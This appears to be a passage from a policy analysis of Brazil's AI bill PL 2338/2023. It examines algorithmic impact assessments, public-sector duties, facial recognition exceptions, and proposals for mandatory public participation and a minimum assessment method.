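None of this automatically exempts a start-up. A three-person company selling a diagnostic tool could still need a full AIA before its first sale, and it cannot know how much simpler its assessment might be until regulators write the rules. A complete exemption would be hard to justify, because a faulty diagnosis does the same harm whatever the company's size. Regulators could instead give small firms a short template and free guidance while keeping the questions about serious harm.

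### Extra duties for public bodies

Public bodies have duties that most companies do not. Article 23 of the approved text (Article 22 in the November draft) requires them to record who used a high-risk system, in which case and for what purpose. They must also give citizens easy access to a human explanation and review. Another article requires them to guarantee data portability and set minimum data standards so that systems can work together.

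The duties in Article 23 would also apply to companies that run public services, and to courts and legislatures in their administrative work. Public bodies would have to make existing systems comply within a period set by the competent authority. This would include the systems the INSS already uses to automate benefit decisions.

The usage records could make an AIA much more informative, for example by showing that staff use a system for purposes nobody assessed. PL 846/2026, a separate bill on AI in government, could add to or overlap with these duties.

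De Jesus's Amendment 132 would have suspended the public-sector governance measures where they endangered public security or hampered investigative tools. It would also have increased criminal penalties for offenders who used AI. Gomes rejected the amendment because the bill deals with civil law rather than criminal matters. That explains why he refused to change the Criminal Code but not the security exemption, since the bill already lists several police uses of AI as high-risk.

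A better reason to reject the exemption is that police can assess an investigative tool and still withhold from publication any details they may need to keep secret. The public also depends more on the assessment when it cannot examine the tool itself.

### The facial recognition gap

Article 13 bans live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with several exceptions. Police can use it in criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, to search for victims and missing people, to catch people committing crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or enforce warrants. CGI.br points out that Article 14 does not expressly list these permitted uses as high-risk. They might therefore be exempt from the main obligations for high-risk systems, including the AIA.

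The exceptions are also broader in practice than they look. To find one fugitive, a camera has to scan everyone who passes, and to detect a crime in progress, it has to be running already. CGI.br cites Buenos Aires, where a system for finding about 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

The monitoring project O Panóptico counted 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security in December 2025. According to CGI.br, they potentially covered 87,154,023 people. These figures do not measure the legal gap exactly, because they are not limited to live systems and cameras have not necessarily scanned everyone potentially covered.

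The gap may be narrower than CGI.br suggests. Article 23 requires an AIA before a public body uses a biometric system for identification. The better view is that police would have to carry out this assessment even if the system is not classed as high-risk. A police force could argue that the requirement covers only high-risk systems, because the article opens by referring to them, but the requirement would then add little, since those systems generally need an AIA under Article 25 anyway. Even with an assessment, people the system wrongly identified might still struggle to claim the rights to explanation and human review that come with high-risk status.

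Adding the permitted uses to Article 14 would remove the doubt. CGI.br prefers to delete the exceptions from Article 13. Regulators could then allow specific uses for public security, criminal prosecution and finding missing people, but only under separate legislation and after a public consultation and a risk assessment.

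## Proposals to require public participation and a minimum method

A September 2025 redraft by Data Privacy Brasil, written for the Chamber's special committee on AI, would make public participation a normal part of every AIA and put a minimum method into the law. It would also bar sectoral authorities from issuing their own rules on AIAs until the ANPD had issued general ones.

### Consultation as the rule

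The Senate text requires public participation in an AIA only where the regulators decide it is needed. Article 25 of the redraft makes participation compulsory by default, and the ANPD, in cooperation with the sectoral authorities, can simplify or waive it only under criteria set in advance.

Nobody could get a waiver until the ANPD had set the criteria for granting one. Until then, a hospital that needed a triage tool during an epidemic would have to consult first. The Chamber could avoid this by writing a narrow emergency exception into the law.

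The redraft also adds participation to the rights in Article 6, alongside explanation, contestation and human review. People affected by a high-risk system could take part in both the preliminary assessment and the AIA, and assessors would have to consider their interests and any objections to the system. Civil society organisations could exercise the right on their behalf. Assessors would have to identify specific risks to vulnerable groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities, and ask those groups to take part.

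In the earlier example of a city's benefit-scoring tool, the assessors would have to seek out applicants without a fixed address. An organisation of homeless people could speak for them, and might point out before the tool is released that a missing address does not show whether an application is honest.

Article 6 covers only people affected by high-risk systems, but the preliminary assessment determines whether a system is high-risk. A developer could therefore argue that nobody has a right to take part until that assessment is over. The drafting also leaves unclear whether a waiver under Article 25 would override the right in Article 6, and who would choose the organisations that represent affected people, which could allow a company to pick one friendly to it.

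### Restoring the method

Article 25-B of the redraft brings back the 2023 bill's four steps (preparation, understanding the risk, mitigation and monitoring) and most of its required contents. Article 25-C sets out a "simplified procedure", also in four steps. Assessors would define the scope, objectives and people responsible; identify and analyse the risks; evaluate the potential effects; and describe the mitigation measures, with continuous monitoring.

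| Must the assessment expressly cover this? | 2023 bill | Senate text | Art. 25-B | Art. 25-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likelihood of harm and number of people affected | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Severity of harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Logic of the system | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for effects on rights, especially discrimination | Yes | No | Yes | No |
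| Training about risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mitigation measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justification of residual risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Informing the public about residual risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Article 25-B restores everything on the 2023 list except severity. Its list skips from letter c to letter e, and it puts the effort needed to mitigate harm under likelihood, where the 2023 bill treated it as part of severity. This looks like a copying mistake, but if it became law, an assessor who recorded only likelihood could rank a common inconvenience above a rare wrongful arrest.

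The redraft keeps the Senate's requirement to record how effective the mitigation measures are, which was not on the 2023 list. But its chapter on assessments does not restore the 2023 rules on assessors' knowledge and independence, on early or speculative evidence of irreversible harm, or on what the published conclusions must cover. A company could follow all four steps while using staff with a stake in the product and publishing only two sentences of conclusions.

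Article 25-C does not specify which assessments can use the simplified procedure. Read literally, it applies to all of them and conflicts with Article 25-B. Data Privacy Brasil presumably meant it for cases where regulators allow a simpler AIA under Article 26. The Chamber would need to make this explicit, because a company free to choose would probably prefer the version without discrimination tests.

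The group justifies these articles by arguing that the first version of the bill had no adequate method and left the matter to sectoral authorities. This is a fair criticism if "the first version" means the Senate text, as it probably does, but it is wrong if it means the 2023 bill, from which Article 25-B takes its steps and nearly all its contents. Both the 2023 bill and Article 25-B name the steps without explaining them, so the lack of explanation in the 2023 bill does not support the group's argument.

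In July 2025, André Batista, a professor at the business school Insper, proposed to the Chamber's committee that Article 26 require proportionate monitoring of adverse effects, limitations and incidents (Batista, 2025, *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*). His definition of an "adverse event" includes a failure that reveals a risk before it has caused any harm. For the INSS's maternity form, such monitoring could have led officials to investigate the sudden rise in refusals without waiting for applicants to appeal.

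### Which regulator should act first

Under the redraft, the ANPD would set the general criteria for AIAs and the intervals between updates "as a priority". Sectoral authorities could then regulate specific aspects, but they would lose their separate powers to relax AIA requirements and to set criteria and intervals.

Data Privacy Brasil gives several reasons for requiring a minimum method. Regulators use the AIA to check whether a company has complied with the law, so enforcement could stall if each sector had to wait for its own authority to define the method. Companies would also face unequal treatment. For example, if the health regulator issued its rules two years before the transport regulator, hospitals would face full enforcement two years before bus companies. A company could also choose its own method in good faith, and an authority could later penalise it for choosing badly.

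These arguments support putting a method in the law more than they support making sectoral authorities wait. Article 25-B would apply to every sector from the same day, which would remove much of the delay and inequality whichever regulator acted first. Making the ANPD go first could cause delay, because the redraft gives it no deadline. A health regulator with its rules ready would have to hold them back until the ANPD acted. The Chamber could set a deadline for the ANPD, after which sectoral authorities could issue provisional rules.

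The concern about penalties is harder to dismiss, since a company could follow Article 25-B and still disagree with a regulator about what "understanding the risk" involves. General guidance from the ANPD would help. Batista has a similar concern about legal certainty, because each authority may make different demands and hinder the market if the law doesn't settle the question.

### The case for sectoral regulators

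The Senate gave sectoral authorities precedence on technical matters in their own markets. In May 2024, the technology policy institute ITS Rio had urged Gomes to go further. Its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) proposed abandoning risk levels fixed in advance. Regulators would instead periodically review how each sector uses AI and set risk levels and duties based on evidence. The institute argued that rigid categories cannot anticipate how people will understand the technology even in the near future.

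ITS Rio's argument extends to assessment methods, although the institute was not writing about them. A bank can test a lending model against years of repayment records, while a hospital needs clinical evidence that a diagnostic tool works for different groups of patients. A regulator that knows the sector can better judge which tests are good enough.

Some organisations that want a stronger bill also support a large role for sectoral regulators. CGI.br praises the Senate's decentralised design, with the ANPD as coordinator. CGI.br would let sectoral authorities decide when to simplify the preliminary assessment, while Data Privacy Brasil would give that power to the ANPD. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, accepts that sectoral agencies should lead in updating the high-risk list while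 the ANPD keeps the system consistent.

A minimum method in the law is compatible with this approach. Article 25-B requires assessors to record their tests and results but does not specify which tests to use. The health regulator could require clinical trials for some tools without changing the four steps. The disagreement is over timing and who can grant exemptions.

### Objections to mandatory participation

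Data Privacy Brasil bases its proposed right to participate on *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2025), an article by law professors Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri. Kaminski and Malgieri argue for stronger duties to consult, but they acknowledge that compliance costs could overwhelm small companies and that constant requests could exhaust the groups companies are supposed to consult. Better-funded organisations might also dominate the process at the expense of more vulnerable people.

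Concern about cost has already affected European law. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act exempted small and medium-sized companies from a duty to consult. The final Act only encourages deployers to involve affected groups in their assessments, so the redraft would be stricter than the EU's rule.

ITS Rio cites one of the few figures on cost, a European estimate that high-risk uses of AI consume 4 to 5 per cent of available investment. The estimate does not separate out the cost of consultation. The institute fears that such costs will push successful start-ups to sell themselves to large companies, which can more easily afford them.

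Coalizão Direitos na Rede also worries about large companies buying small ones, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if small firms had lighter duties for high-risk systems, large companies could avoid the law by letting small firms build the systems and then buying those firms. Because the AIA continues throughout a system's life, regulators could address both concerns by allowing a small firm a simpler consultation at first and requiring a full one if a larger company took over the system.

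Participants also need to be paid for their time. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest public funding, perhaps from fines on large technology companies or a special tax, because people paid by a developer may find it harder to oppose its product. The redraft's provisions on participation include no funding. A small disability organisation might therefore have the right to comment on many recruitment tools but too few staff to read most of the assessments.

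Repeated consultations can also waste effort when the same problem appears in many systems. Kaminski and Malgieri recommend involving affected groups more in setting general rules, so that they do not have to repeat themselves for every product. The ANPD could, for example, consult disability organisations once about standards for all recruitment tools, then use its power to simplify consultation on tools that meet those standards. This would reduce delays for companies too.

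#### Trade secrets and access to information

The redraft gives people a right to participate but no express right to see the draft assessment or the test results, so they may know too little about a system to say much about it. This is a common weakness. Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* reviewed several laws and other instruments on AI and found that none adequately provided the transparency and expertise people need to take part meaningfully.

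Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Kaminski and Malgieri consider this concern largely overblown, and suggest that regulators could pass on useful results without exposing the secrets. They point to draft Californian rules under which a business could report its system's error rates for different demographic groups to the regulator. A homeless people's organisation could learn a lot from the error rate for applicants with no address, even without the source code.

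Fraud detection is a harder case, because even a general account of a system's weaknesses could help people evade it. Regulators could share the most sensitive details only with a few representatives of the affected people, bound by confidentiality. That would be better than excluding affected people altogether, though the representatives would find it harder to consult them.

#### Consultation as a formality

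A company could also survey people and ignore their answers. Kaminski and Malgieri criticise European data protection guidance for suggesting consultation by survey, and prefer methods that allow discussion, such as focus groups and citizens' assemblies. They also propose that companies record and report when they go ahead despite objections. A certain number of objections could trigger closer supervision, and in the strictest version affected people could veto a system.

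The redraft requires assessors only to consider objections. Requiring them to explain why they rejected an objection would add little work, since they should have thought about it anyway, and the regulator could check their explanations. A veto for affected people would be much harder to design, because they often disagree. Some benefit applicants, for example, might accept a less accurate tool if it meant faster payment.

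Kaminski and Malgieri argue more broadly that affected people are "rights-holders" rather than just another set of stakeholders. Because an AI system may affect their rights to privacy and non-discrimination, they should be able to defend those rights together as well as individually. If enough people contested a system's decisions, for instance, the regulator could require a new assessment or even withdraw the system. Kaminski and Malgieri add that a lack of challenges would not prove a system acceptable, since vulnerable people may be unable to complain.

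If consultation is only a way to gather information, a regulator can reasonably waive it when there is little left to learn, but waiving a right requires a stronger reason, and saving a company money may not be enough. Data Privacy Brasil calls participation a right, but its redraft lets the ANPD waive it without defining the criteria. The Chamber could resolve this by allowing simplified consultation fairly freely and limiting full waivers to emergencies.

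### Evidence on consultation and templates

Research gives some reason to doubt that companies will consult affected people voluntarily. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. It found that companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers and compliance, and concluded that established practices for involving them contribute little to responsible AI.

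This supports a legal duty, but compliance is already one of the commercial motives for consultation, so a new duty could simply produce more consultation designed to satisfy regulators. The survey and interviews covered how practitioners work and did not test whether consultation makes an assessment more accurate.

Ajmani (2025) interviewed twelve people who had unclear or indirect relationships with AI, for an hour each. The study's "ladder" of meaningful participation starts with whether people have enough information and understanding to make a decision. That strengthens the case for giving participants the draft assessment, but interviews with twelve deliberately chosen people cannot show how often consultation uncovers a harm. A more direct test would have several teams assess the same system, with only some consulting affected people, and compare the harms they predicted with those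 that later occurred.

Some early evidence on templates comes from a classroom experiment described in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023). In March 2023, 38 students worked in small teams on one of two imaginary AI products, using a template from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government. Afterwards, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale.

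The study was small, ran no significance tests and had no group working without a template, so discussion alone might explain some of the change. New concerns tended to reflect the wording of the template, which is the study's most useful finding for Brazil. Microsoft's template asked about stereotyping, and five students who used it listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, while nobody using the other templates did. If professional assessors behave similarly, leaving severity out of Article 25-B could make them less likely to consider it.
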